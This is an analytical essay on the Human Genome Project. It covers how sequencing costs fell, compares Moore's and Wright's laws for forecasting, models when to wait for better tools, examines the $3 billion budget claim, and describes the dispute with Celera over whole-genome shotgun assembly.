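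| October 2009 | Illumina and SOLiD | $0.78 | 30x | $70,000 |

NHGRI's graph of sequencing costs includes a line for Moore's law, the observation that computing power for a given price doubles about every two years. The cost of sequencing fell far below that line, but almost all of the drop below it came after the project ended. The graph begins only a year and a half before the project's end, and over that period the cost of a genome fell by 44%. Halving every two years would have reduced it to $56.6 million by March 2003, slightly more than the actual figure.

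The estimated cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $70,000 in October 2009. The centres had switched to machines that worked differently. Illumina's machines, for example, attach millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface, add one fluorescent letter to each, photograph the surface, and repeat the last two steps. They read all the fragments at once, whereas an ABI 3700 could read only 96 at a time.

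The new machines produced much shorter reads, at 75 to 150 letters for Illumina and SOLiD. Short reads are harder to place, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage to 30x. The cost of a million letters fell about 500-fold in those two years, but a genome needed five times as many letters, so the cost of a genome fell about 100-fold.

Even at 30x, the estimate since 2008 assumes that a laboratory can fit its reads onto an existing human genome, and the project produced the first one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe the low cost of later genomes as a result of the high cost of the first. The famous part of the curve therefore cannot explain why the Human Genome Project finished early, because such cheap sequencing depended on the project's results and arrived more than four years too late to help.

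### What the curve leaves out

NHGRI's cost estimates include the labour, chemicals, overheads and machines needed to produce raw sequence, spreading the price of a machine over three years. They exclude quality assessment, developing new technology, managing individual projects, finishing (closing gaps and correcting doubtful letters), and most of the work done after the sequence is read, including assembly and interpretation.

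The cost per genome was also hypothetical, because in the early years the centres mostly sequenced other species. NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rates, and in October 2005 its estimate was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is about the same size and came out that year, had cost about $30 million, partly because the work began when sequencing was more expensive.

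NHGRI also changed what it counted as a cost. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the centres' early reports included some technology and software development, and in the period that began in 2004 NHGRI moved to a narrower "production only" count. The estimated cost of a genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, from $40.2 million to $20.4 million, by far the largest percentage drop in any six months of Sanger sequencing on the curve. Some of that drop may come from the narrower count, although Wetterstrand and LoTempio do not say how much. From April 2004 to October 2007 the cost fell by about 26% a year, slightly more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

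The cost of a finished letter is a better guide for the project itself. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Goals* gives it as under nine cents in November 2002. A raw letter cost about a third of a cent that autumn. At 6x coverage, each letter of the genome needs six raw letters, which together cost about two cents. Raw sequencing therefore leaves up to seven cents of the finished cost unexplained.

Finishing probably accounted for most of the difference in cost between raw and finished sequence. After a computer had assembled the reads, a specialist had to look at each gap or doubtful stretch, choose an experiment that might resolve it and check the result. NHGRI describes this as "very labor-intensive" and estimates that turning the draft of June 2000 into the finished sequence cost about $150 million worldwide. That is five cents for each of the three billion letters, or about seven cents for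 each letter not already finished in June 2000. These figures match the difference only roughly, because the $150 million covers three years of changing costs and probably paid for extra reads too. Mapping, assembly and quality checks also account for some of the difference. The raw and finished costs are also for products of different quality, since NHGRI accepted raw letters with a one in 100 chance of error, 100 times the rate allowed in finished sequence.

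The same distinction helps explain another of NHGRI's estimates, that a second human reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. At nine cents a letter, three billion letters would cost $270 million. The $50 million estimate is close to the cost curve and seems to describe something more like a draft.

By the end of the project, producing raw reads was a small part of the cost of a finished letter, and most of the cost was work that needed human judgement. Laboratories later avoided much of this expense by not finishing their sequences. NHGRI reports that nearly all human genomes sequenced in 2015 were drafts, which researchers compared with the finished reference. The drafts were good enough for most purposes, but only because that reference already existed.

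### Where the improvement came from

When the Human Genome Project began, NIH was not used to paying for new instruments. Some reviewers thought laboratories should develop technology on the side, not with a separate grant. NIH therefore set up a separate panel to judge genome proposals and invited physicists, engineers and computer scientists to apply. Of the 68 researchers who won genome technology grants under its calls from 1988 to 1995, 28 had never received NIH money.

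Some of the grants paid for improvements to existing methods, often at the centres producing the data, and others paid for entirely new ways to read DNA. Schloss, who directed NHGRI's sequencing technology programme, concludes that the innovations that helped the project most directly were "evolutionary in nature" and came out of data production. The more radical methods succeeded mostly after the project ended. This judgement is easier to believe because someone in that job might be expected to give the radical methods more credit.

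Three grants for new ways of reading DNA led to useful products, but none was ready before the Human Genome Project ended in 2003. In 1989, Daniel Branton and David Deamer had the idea of reading DNA by pulling it through a tiny hole in a membrane. They won an NHGRI grant in 1995 and published a proof of principle in 1996, but by Schloss's account the first commercial machine did not appear until 2015. Stephen Quake received a grant in 1997 to sequence single molecules, and a company sold the first machine based on that work in 2008. Edward Cox, a biologist at Princeton, won a grant in 1991 to read DNA with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. His work led to a way of stretching out long DNA molecules, which a company turned into a mapping product in 2013.

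The agencies seem to have expected this. According to a summary by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which hosts an archive of the project, the 1998 plan called for supporting novel technologies that might take five to ten years to develop. A sequencing centre had little reason to wait that long, since it had to report its output several times a year. But it could test a small change on thousands of samples and soon find out whether the change saved money.

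Even small changes could disrupt a centre's work. Myers recalled that altering a working pipeline would "mess up your production". The solution was a development group almost separate from production but close enough to know which step was slowing everything down.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much credit the centres deserve. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, write that better machines were the main reason for the large falls in cost, especially after about 2007, but that economies of scale and refinements inside the centres also saved a significant amount. This can be reconciled with Schloss's view, because capillary machines, though a large improvement, still used Sanger's chemistry and reached the project through centres that had to make them work at scale. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the official cost estimate fell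 13-fold without any change of basic method. Even allowing for the change in bookkeeping, a lot of that fall must have come from better use and gradual improvement of the same kind of machine.

Private companies built the machines with outside help. According to Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, money from NHGRI and the Energy Department contributed significantly to the use of capillaries for sequencing. The sequencing centres were among the first customers and told the manufacturers what went wrong. They were also large customers. NHGRI's budget for them grew from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, which must have made a better sequencing machine look like a good investment.

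The historian Joseph November would give commercial forces more attention than NHGRI does. In *More than Moore's Mores* (2018), he argues that the institute's comparison with computer chips glosses over who was responsible for the improvement, and notes that advances in computing helped to speed up sequencing. The criticism seems fair, since the graph doesn't separate the contributions of grants, companies and the centres' staff.

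In 2004, after the project had ended, NHGRI began a programme to cut the cost of sequencing 100-fold in five years, to about $100,000 a genome, and another 100-fold in the five years after that. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* dates the awards from 2004 to 2014. The official estimate fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009, almost exactly on time. It was still above $5,000 in October 2014, but fell below $1,500 late the next year. Schloss says that the programme helped to fund versions of nearly all the newer sequencing technologies now on sale. That is a good record for government grants, though many companies also spent their own money, and it is hard to know what they would have done without the programme.

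### Moore's law and Wright's law

Anyone who plans a long project around an improving tool needs some way to predict the improvement. There are two standard formulas. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time:

p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on cumulative output, the total number of units that people have ever produced:

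p(x) = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

The two formulas suggest different strategies. If costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, a project can save money by waiting. If they fall with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, waiting helps only if someone else is producing, and a project can make a tool cheaper by using it. Moore's law is a slightly misleading name, because time alone does not lower costs. November points out that chip makers drew up a shared plan with targets and deadlines, then worked hard to meet them.

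NHGRI's figures give a rough value of w for Sanger sequencing. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the centres' cumulative output rose from 16 billion letters to 563 billion, just over five doublings, while the cost of a million letters fell from $5,292 to $397. This gives w = 0.73, which means the cost fell by about 40% with each doubling. The real rate was probably higher, because the count leaves out everything the centres had sequenced before the first cost report. If that earlier work came to 25 billion letters, which is only a guess, the cost fell by about 49% per doubling.

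Neither formula would have predicted how far the cost then fell. If the trend of those six years had continued, a million letters would have cost about $170 in October 2009 according to Moore's law and about $22 according to Wright's law. The actual cost was $0.78. Letters from the new machines were less useful because the reads were shorter, but even if five of them were worth only one Sanger letter, the Wright's law estimate would have been too high by a factor of almost six and the Moore's law estimate by a factor of more than 40. The comparison also favours Wright's law, because its estimate uses the centres' actual output, which a forecaster would not have known in advance and which grew so much partly because of the new low prices.

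One technology is a poor test of a general rule. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, it fitted the formulas to the data available at a past date and measured how well they predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

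Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows as e^(gt), where g is its growth rate, then under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with μ = −wg. Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship held closely across their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that when one formula made a large error, the other usually did too. So a planner can learn little from the data about whether to wait or start producing.

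Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by μ plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If K is the typical size of a shock, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has a typical error, in logarithms, of about:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

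The τ under the root comes from the accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from estimating the trend from limited data. In the paper's tests of more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with time in roughly this way, but they were larger than the simple formula implies because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next.

Using NHGRI's curve, they found that DNA sequencing had both the fastest improvement and the largest shocks of any technology in their table, with μ = −0.84 and K = 0.83. The cost fell by 57% in an average year, by 81% in a year one typical shock better than average, and barely at all in a year one typical shock worse. Under the formula, a five-year forecast based on five years of data is typically off by a factor of 14, compared with about two for transistors, where K is 0.24.

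Those figures exaggerate the uncertainty that the genome project's managers faced, because much of the volatility came from the change of machines in 2008. But sequencing fits a general pattern in which the technologies that improve fastest also tend to be the least predictable. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

Some technologies do not get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant fall in cost. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

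## How the plan relied on falling costs, and what "early and under budget" means

The planners of the Human Genome Project could not have afforded to sequence the genome at 1990 prices. Their budget worked only if sequencing became several times cheaper during the project, so they postponed most of the sequencing and spent the first years on other work.

In April 2003 NHGRI reported that the project had cost $2.7 billion, 10% less than the $3 billion that Congress had expected, both in 1991 dollars. This saving is oddly small, given that the cost of a finished letter had fallen by more than 95% since 1990.

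### Where the $3 billion came from

The first estimates were far lower. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, traces them to a University of California fundraising effort in 1984, which led to the Santa Cruz workshop the next year. The organisers expected the project to cost about $100 million and take 10 to 20 years. Estimates collected by Cook-Deegan show that the figure grew 30-fold within three years.

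| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Santa Cruz workshop | $25 million to $40 million for an institute, plus about $10 million a year |
| December 1985 | Charles DeLisi, Energy Department | $100 million to $150 million a year for somewhat more than a decade |
| June 1986 | Walter Gilbert | $3 billion, at $1 a letter |
| February 1987 | Energy Department's scientific advisers | $200 million a year |
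| 1988 | National Research Council committee | $200 million a year for 15 years |
| 1988 | Congress's Office of Technology Assessment | $47 million in the first year, rising to $228 million within five years |

The Energy Department's advisers had been discussing $20 million to $40 million a year, the most they thought politically possible. Leroy Hood, whose group had built the fluorescent sequencing machine, arrived an hour late with notes for a programme costing $200 million to $300 million a year. After a shocked silence, someone asked whether such a sum was possible. Hood replied by asking whether the budget would drive the vision or the other way round. The group settled on $200 million.

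The National Research Council committee reached the same figure differently. David Botstein, who had warned in 1986 against a biological Space Shuttle, offered the other members a choice of $50 million, $100 million or $200 million a year. At $50 million the project would finish in 2025, and at $200 million it would finish in 2000. James Watson feared that people would pick the middle option to seem reasonable, and suggested adding a fourth, at $500 million. The members then converged on about $200 million. Counting from 1990, Botstein's slowest plan would have cost $1.75 billion in total and his fastest $2 billion, so finishing 25 years sooner would have cost only a seventh more.

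The agreement between the committees is weaker evidence than it looks. Cook-Deegan points out that few people made the estimates, that they met constantly, and that Hood advised all three bodies. The estimators mostly worked out how many people could usefully be employed on each task, and relied on "highly subjective intuitions" for the rest. At the Office of Technology Assessment's workshop, participants agreed on the cost of maps but argued about sequencing. The office then refused to project more than five years ahead, and considered any projection beyond two years highly suspect.

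The $3 billion was mainly an allowance of $200 million a year for 15 years. It happened to match Gilbert's figure of $1 a letter, though according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the 1988 committee's range of $3 billion to $6 billion did assume a cost of $1 to $2 a letter. But a programme funded by a yearly allowance is unlikely to overspend by much. The greater risk was that by 2005 it would have spent the money without finishing the sequence.

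### The prices of 1990

In their joint plan of April 1990, the U.S. Department of Energy and NIH estimated that laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA were spending $2 to $5 per finished letter, including salaries and overheads. At those prices, three billion letters would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the project's entire budget. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 letters a day. At that rate, one person would have needed 1.5 million working days, or about 6,000 years, to sequence the genome. Laboratories worldwide had so far sequenced a total of slightly more than five million letters of human DNA.

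The agencies calculated they could stay within the original estimates only if routine sequencing eventually cost well below 50 cents a letter. Even at 50 cents, the human sequence would cost $1.5 billion, half the budget. The plan therefore depended on costs falling by at least 75% to 90%, which nobody yet knew how to achieve. The agencies admitted it was "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would be enough.

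As a safeguard, the planners would not consider sequencing anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost fell to 50 cents a letter. In the meantime, laboratories would run pilot projects on stretches of 200,000 to one million letters.

Some people had been more optimistic. In 1991 Cook-Deegan wrote that 1987 predictions that sequencing would cost "only a few pennies a base" had clearly been wrong. By 2002 a finished base cost less than nine cents, so the predictions were wrong mainly about timing.

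### Why the saving was only 10%

At nine cents a letter, sequencing three billion letters costs $270 million, which is $1.2 billion less than at 50 cents. The project saved only $300 million, partly because nine cents was the cost in November 2002 and the centres had sequenced many of their letters earlier, at higher prices. Human sequencing was also a much smaller part of the project than its name suggests.

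DOE's *Budget*, the Energy Department's table of American spending on the project, describes human sequencing as "only a small fraction" of the total. The money also paid for work on bacteria, yeast, worms, flies and mice, for new technology and computing, and for studies of the ethical and legal consequences, which received 3% to 5% of each agency's genome budget. In 1990 the agencies expected to spend 45% to 55% of the first five years' money on human studies, including the maps, and 20% to 30% on model organisms. The rest would go to databases, training, administration and so on.

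Wetterstrand and LoTempio list what NHGRI gave each of its sequencing centres from 1996. Comparing the yearly totals with all American spending on the project shows that the sequencing money arrived late.

| Year | All US genome project funding | NHGRI's sequencing centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $243.2 million | $23.3 million | 10% |
| 1997 | $266.8 million | $42.5 million | 16% |
| 1998 | $303.8 million | $71.1 million | 23% |
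| 1999 | $315.6 million | $130.0 million | 41% |
| 2000 | $360.6 million | $150.2 million | 42% |
| 2001 | $394.8 million | $190.3 million | 48% |
| 2002 | $434.3 million | $199.3 million | 46% |

The centres received about $800 million over the seven years, roughly a fifth of what the two agencies spent on genome research between 1988 and 2003. The $800 million excludes the Energy Department's own sequencing centre but includes sequencing of other species.

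The table also shows that spending on sequencing rose while its price fell. The agencies used the lower price to sequence more, and sooner, instead of returning money. In 2003, NHGRI listed several "bonus" results that most scientists had not expected until much later, including draft genomes of the mouse and the rat. If the agencies had stuck to the human sequence, they might have saved more, but biologists would have had fewer genomes to compare it with.

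### What the $2.7 billion includes

In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Adam Felsenfeld and Kris Wetterstrand, both of NHGRI, conclude that the $2.7 billion figure is "not useful as a point of comparison" for the cost of genomes over time. The total depends on which activities one counts. The project's early work included sequencing a bacterium, yeast, a worm and a fly, and NHGRI was not the only funder of some of these. Starting in 1996, NIH also spent a substantial amount on pilot sequencing of human DNA. Contributions from outside the United States are hard to estimate, and published totals do not treat all these items consistently.

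They object to treating $2.7 billion as the price of the first human genome, as people often do when they compare it with the few hundred dollars a genome costs today. The $2.7 billion paid for a research programme that lasted more than 12 years, including the reference sequence that today's cheap genomes depend on.

The figure is more useful as a test of the promise to Congress, because both it and the $3 billion budget cover only American spending. NHGRI counted what NIH and the Department of Energy (DOE) spent and left out the Wellcome Trust and the other foreign funders. In 1990 the two agencies had welcomed foreign money on the understanding that it would shorten the project, but insisted that it should not reduce American spending. Construction costs are harder to compare, because the 1988 committee allowed $55 million a year in the early years for construction and other capital costs,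 while DOE leaves construction out of its table and calls it a very small part of the budget.

The adjustment for inflation matters more. The yearly figures in the table add up to $3.8 billion between 1988 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation. In 1991 dollars, the total from October 1990 to April 2003 is about $2.7 billion if prices rose by 3.5% a year, which matches the official result. If they rose by 2.5% a year, close to American consumer inflation in that period, the total is about $2.9 billion, and more than half the saving disappears. The higher rate is defensible because research costs tend to rise faster than consumer prices, but a saving that depends so heavily on one percentage point of inflation is not strong evidence of thrift.

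The project came in under budget only because it finished early. It spent $2.7 billion over twelve and a half years, an average of $216 million a year, slightly more than the planned $200 million. At that rate, the full 15 years would have cost more than $3.2 billion.

### When the clock started

The promised date of 2005 was 15 years after the official start in October 1990. But Congress had been funding genome research at both agencies since the fiscal year that began in October 1987, and the 1988 committee had proposed a 15-year programme. Measured from that first funding, the project took 15 and a half years and was slightly late.

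According to Cook-Deegan, Watson declared that the project should officially begin with fiscal year 1991 because the first few years had been spent getting organised. This was reasonable, since it would be unfair to start counting the 15 years before the programme had anything like the money its planners had asked for. The two agencies received $161 million in those first three years combined, less than the plan required for one year. Funding did not pass $200 million a year until 1995, and by then inflation had reduced its value.

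The claim that the project finished early is therefore better supported than the claim that it saved money. In 1990 the agencies gave Congress a completion date, and they beat it by more than two years, with less money at the beginning than they had assumed. But their 1998 plan had moved the deadline to the end of 2003, and they finished about eight months before that. They had also narrowed what counted as a complete sequence.

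### Maps first, most of the sequence last

The 1988 committee had recommended starting with maps, smaller genomes and better technology, and sequencing the human genome later, only if someone found a way to do it at a reasonable cost. Laboratories could already make genetic maps in 1988, and biologists hunting for disease genes could use a map long before anyone had sequenced the DNA between its markers. The public project also needed physical maps for its clone-by-clone method. So most of the early work would have been worth doing even if sequencing had stayed expensive.

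Six American universities began pilot sequencing of human DNA in April 1996. By then the two agencies had spent more than $880 million since the official start, and about 99% of the genome was still unsequenced. Large-scale sequencing followed in 1999. By the end of that year, researchers had sequenced 442 million letters, or 15% of the total, according to Nextgov's *Crunching through the human genome* (2000).

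Nearly three-quarters of the project's time had gone, and at its average pace until then it would have finished in the 2050s. The centres did the remaining 85% in a little over three years.

### How long a job takes when the tool keeps improving

A simple model shows why so much of the work can come at the end. Suppose a job would take 100 years at today's speed, and the speed of the tool doubles every two years. The growth rate r is then (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a year. A team that always uses the latest version works e^(rt) times as fast after t years as it did at the start. By time T, it has completed this many years' worth of work at today's speed:

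(e^(rT) − 1) / r

Setting this equal to 100 gives T = 10.3 years.

| Years since the start | Share of the job done |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 10.3 | 100% |

The team does about half the work in the last two years, because with each doubling of speed it does slightly more than in all the years before. Martin Rechsteiner worried that the genome project might be only half-finished after 15 years, but in this model it would then need just two more.

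That reply depends on the trend continuing. If the tool stops improving after eight years, the job takes 11.5 years, which is a tolerable delay. If it stops after four, the job takes 27 years. A slower but steady trend does less damage than stopping after four years. If the tool doubles in speed every four years, half as often as assumed, the job still finishes in 17. *Simulations* (2012), an account of the pitfalls of computer modelling, warns that Moore's law merely extends a past trend, which will break down sooner or later.

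The genome project's work was concentrated even later than the model's, because its sequencing budget also grew. NHGRI's centres had more than eight times as much money in 2002 as in 1996, and each dollar bought more letters.

### When it pays to wait

The model assumes that a team can replace its tool whenever a better one appears. But a small laboratory may have only enough money for one machine, and a spacecraft has to make its whole journey with the engine it left with. In such cases, a team may finish sooner by waiting for a better tool.

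Let N be the number of years the job would take with today's tool. If the team waits s years before it buys, the job then takes N e^(−rs) years, so the team finishes at time:

s + N e^(−rs)

Waiting adds to the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

1 − rN e^(−rs) = 0, which means N e^(−rs) = 1/r

The left side of the second equation is the length of the job when the team starts. So the team should wait until the job would take 1/r years, then begin. While the job is longer than that, another year of waiting shortens it by more than a year.

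With the same numbers as before, 1/r is 2.9 years. The team should wait 10.2 years and will finish 13.1 years from now. If it started now, it would need the full 100 years, and if it started in five years, it would finish in 22.7. Starting too late delays the finish much less than starting too early, since a team that waits 12 years finishes in 13.6.

Waiting also costs less. The patient team pays for 2.9 years of work, while the team that upgrades throughout pays for 10.3 years and finishes less than three years sooner.

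In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out this rule for computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 1/r is 26 months, and any calculation shorter than that should start immediately. For one that would take 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish about three months earlier than by starting at once.

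The same reasoning can leave everyone waiting, which Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls an "incentive trap". A crew that expects a faster ship to overtake it has a reason to stay at home, and so does the next crew, as long as people expect progress to continue. But Kennedy calculates that there is a best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the example of a six-light-year journey, with growth of 1.4% a year. The travellers should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years.

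### When the tool improves only through use

These calculations all assume that the tool improves at the same rate whatever the team does. If it improves because people use it, as in Wright's law, a team that waits may find the tool no better than before.

Take the same 100-year job, but suppose that this team is the tool's only user and spends the same amount each year. Under Wright's law, a fixed yearly budget then buys output at a rate that grows as x^w, where x is cumulative output and w was roughly 0.73 for Sanger sequencing. Measure output in years of work at today's speed, and suppose that everyone's past output comes to one such year. The team has to take x from 1 to 101, and adding up the time for each step gives:

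(101^0.27 − 1) / 0.27 = 9.2 years

This is close to the 10.3 years of the first model, but it implies the opposite about waiting. If the team does nothing for ten years, the tool will be no faster, and the job will still take 9.2 years from then. The estimate depends on how much experience people already have. If past output comes to two and a half years' worth, each new unit adds proportionally less to it, and the job takes 16 years.

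The genome project was between these cases. Computers would have become faster without it, and companies had other customers for enzymes and dyes. But much of the improvement came from the sequencing centres' own work and orders, so cheap sequencing would probably have come later if the agencies had waited for it.

The planners could postpone most of the sequencing without stopping the improvement because they paid for pilots first. The pilots gave laboratories practice and showed NHGRI which ones were good at the work. Of the eight centres it funded in 1996, three received nothing after 1998, while three others received about 85% of the sequencing budget by 2002. NHGRI spent $137 million on its centres from 1996 to 1998, about a sixth of what it gave them up to 2002. It could have saved that money by waiting until 1999, but it would then have had to start large-scale sequencing with centres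 that had never tried it.

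## What competition from Celera changed

In January 1998 NHGRI called for applications to start large-scale sequencing of the human genome. Four months later a new company, soon named Celera, announced that it would sequence the whole genome itself by 2001. Over the next ten months the leaders of the public project brought their deadlines forward twice, and participants still disagree about how much of that was due to Celera.

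### From the announcement to the two papers

On 9 May 1998, Perkin-Elmer (1998), the parent company of Applied Biosystems, announced that it would form the company that became Celera with Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist who ran a non-profit sequencing institute. It expected the new company to have more sequencing capacity than the rest of the world combined. At the time, laboratories had sequenced about 3% of the human genome. The public project's leaders met at Cold Spring Harbor three days later. In *Rivals*, a chapter of his memoir, Sulston (2002) describes them as in "various stages of shock, anger and despair".

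That summer, each public centre sequenced a region of its choice using both its usual method and the company's. According to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, the centres agreed that they could go much faster by adding raw capacity but would get only a good draft. In September, the planners proposed a working draft in 2001 and a finished sequence by the end of 2003, according to NIH's *National Human Genome Research Institute*. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* presented the plan as a response to Celera and noted that the draft's target date was roughly the same as the company's.

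The leaders moved the date again in February 1999, at a meeting in Houston. Francis Collins recalls in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001) that he had estimated the five largest centres could produce 36 million reads a year once their new funding arrived. At 500 letters a read and a 75% success rate, that is 13.5 billion letters, or 4.5x coverage, which is enough for a draft. He therefore proposed to cover 90% of the genome by spring 2000, at least 18 months ahead of the plan the agencies had published four months earlier.

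Some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, and experience suggested that attempts to more than double or triple output in a year almost never worked. Robert Waterston doubted that it was feasible. Sulston (2002), in *Playing Politics*, recalls siding with Collins, partly because early release would prevent the sequence itself from being patented. By the end of the day Sulston was dividing up the chromosomes on the blackboard.

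In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million over ten months to three centres, at the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and Baylor. The Energy Department put $40 million into its own centre. The consortium fell well behind its projections by September, then recovered. It had one billion letters in public databases in November and two billion in March 2000.

| Date of plan | Working draft | Finished sequence |
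|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | End of 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Celera's computers finished their first assembly of the genome on 23 June 2000, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Three days later, Collins and Venter announced their results together at the White House with President Clinton. The public project published its draft in *Nature* on 15 February 2001, and Celera published its sequence in *Science* the next day.

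### Two ways to put a genome together

Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing. Eric Lander, who led the Whitehead centre, compared this to shredding many copies of a book and rebuilding one copy sentence by sentence. The public project used clone-by-clone sequencing, which in this analogy means first dividing the book into ordered chapters, then shredding and rebuilding each chapter separately.

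Clone-by-clone sequencing has four steps:

1. Cut many copies of the genome into fragments of 100,000 to 200,000 letters and insert each fragment into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.
2. Map the fragments by looking for landmarks they share, and choose an overlapping set that covers each chromosome.
3. Break each chosen fragment into small random pieces, read them, and assemble the reads by computer.
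4. Join neighbouring fragments where they overlap.

Whole-genome shotgun leaves out the map until the end:

1. Break many copies of the genome into random pieces. Celera used pieces of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters.
2. Read both ends of each piece and record which two reads belong together.
3. Compare all the reads and join those that overlap into unbroken stretches, called contigs.
4. Use the paired reads to put contigs in order, with gaps of roughly known length between them. A set of contigs linked in this way is called a scaffold.
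5. Find each scaffold's place on a chromosome, using landmarks from a map.

Skipping the early mapping saved time but not much money. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), put the cost of making the map and preparing the clones at no more than about a tenth of the total. They worried mainly that the result of whole-genome shotgun would be much harder to turn into a finished sequence.

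Both methods depend on random reads. The rule that a fraction e^(−c) of letters stays unread at coverage c comes from a 1988 paper by Lander and Michael Waterman. Let G be the length of the genome, L the length of a read and N the number of reads, so that the coverage c is NL/G. The chance that one random read includes a particular letter is L/G. The chance that all N reads miss it is:

(1 − L/G)^N ≈ e^(−NL/G) = e^(−c)

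A gap opens after a read if no other read starts within its length. The chance of that is also about e^(−c), so the expected number of gaps is N e^(−c). For three billion letters and 500-letter reads, the estimates are:

| Coverage | Reads | Share of letters unread | Letters unread | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 30 million | 0.67% | 20 million | 202,000 |
| 8x | 48 million | 0.034% | 1 million | 16,000 |
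| 10x | 60 million | 0.0045% | 136,000 | 2,700 |

Real projects do worse than the formula predicts, because a program can't reliably detect an overlap of fewer than about 40 letters and some stretches of DNA don't grow well in bacteria. Even so, the table shows why Venter was confident. He predicted that 10x coverage would leave fewer than 5,000 contigs, in line with the formula. Maynard Olson, who led one of the public project's laboratories, expected more than 100,000 separate pieces.

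The formula ignores repeated sequences, which were the main reason for doubt. Suppose part of a chromosome runs A–R–B–R–C–R–D, where A, B, C and D are unique and R is a repeat 2,000 letters long. Reads of 500 letters can show that A, B and C each lead into R, and that R leads into B, C and D. But the same reads fit the order A–R–C–R–B–R–D equally well, even at 80x coverage, because no read spans R. A program may also merge the three copies of R into one.

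Paired reads can settle the order. If a 10,000-letter piece starts in A and ends in B, A and B must be neighbours. Celera's pieces, counting their unread middles, covered the genome about 39 times over, so by the same formula almost every point lay within at least one. But a pair doesn't help when a repeat is longer than the piece the reads came from. Clone-by-clone sequencing avoids most of this problem because each 170,000-letter fragment is assembled separately and contains few of a repeat's many copies.

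Nobody could test whole-genome shotgun on the human genome until almost all the reads existed. As Omics Omics' *Craig Venter Reflections* (2026) explains, Celera therefore tried it first on the fruit fly, whose genome is about a twentieth the size. It worked, but only about 3% of the fly's genome consists of repeats, and the assembly used almost 15x coverage.

### The dispute over Celera's assembly

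Celera stopped at about half the coverage Venter had planned for the human genome. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), the company's paper, reports 27 million reads from nine months of work, or 5.1x coverage. To make up the difference, Celera took the public project's sequence from the public database, cut it by computer into 550-letter pieces and assembled them together with its own reads. According to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, the company said that using the public data had saved about $60 million and that its original plan would have worked. Lander said the plan "didn't work."

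Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued that the shredded public data was very different from random reads because each piece overlapped the next by exactly half its length. This left no gaps between the pieces of any assembled stretch, so a program could easily reassemble the stretch. They tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22 and got far longer contigs from evenly spaced pieces at 2x coverage than from random reads at 5x.

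Venter and four colleagues at Celera, including Myers and Sutton, replied a few weeks later in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They objected that chromosome 22 is only 1% of the genome and was already finished, whereas most of the public data was rough draft. Their program had to accept imperfect matches because the draft contained errors, and it had to handle repeats from the other 99% of the genome. When they repeated the test under these conditions, the contigs became much shorter.

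| Test on chromosome 22 | Who ran it | Half the sequence lay in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Random reads, 2x | Waterston and colleagues | About 2,000 letters |
| Random reads, 5x | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 letters |
| Evenly spaced pieces, 2x | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 letters |
| Evenly spaced pieces, 2x, exact matches only | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 letters |
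| The same, accepting 94% matches | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 letters |
| The same, mixed with the rest of the public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 letters |

The reply is convincing about the order of the sequence. Half of Celera's published sequence was in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. Contigs of 20,400 letters are too short to explain that, so the long-range order must have come mainly from Celera's paired reads.

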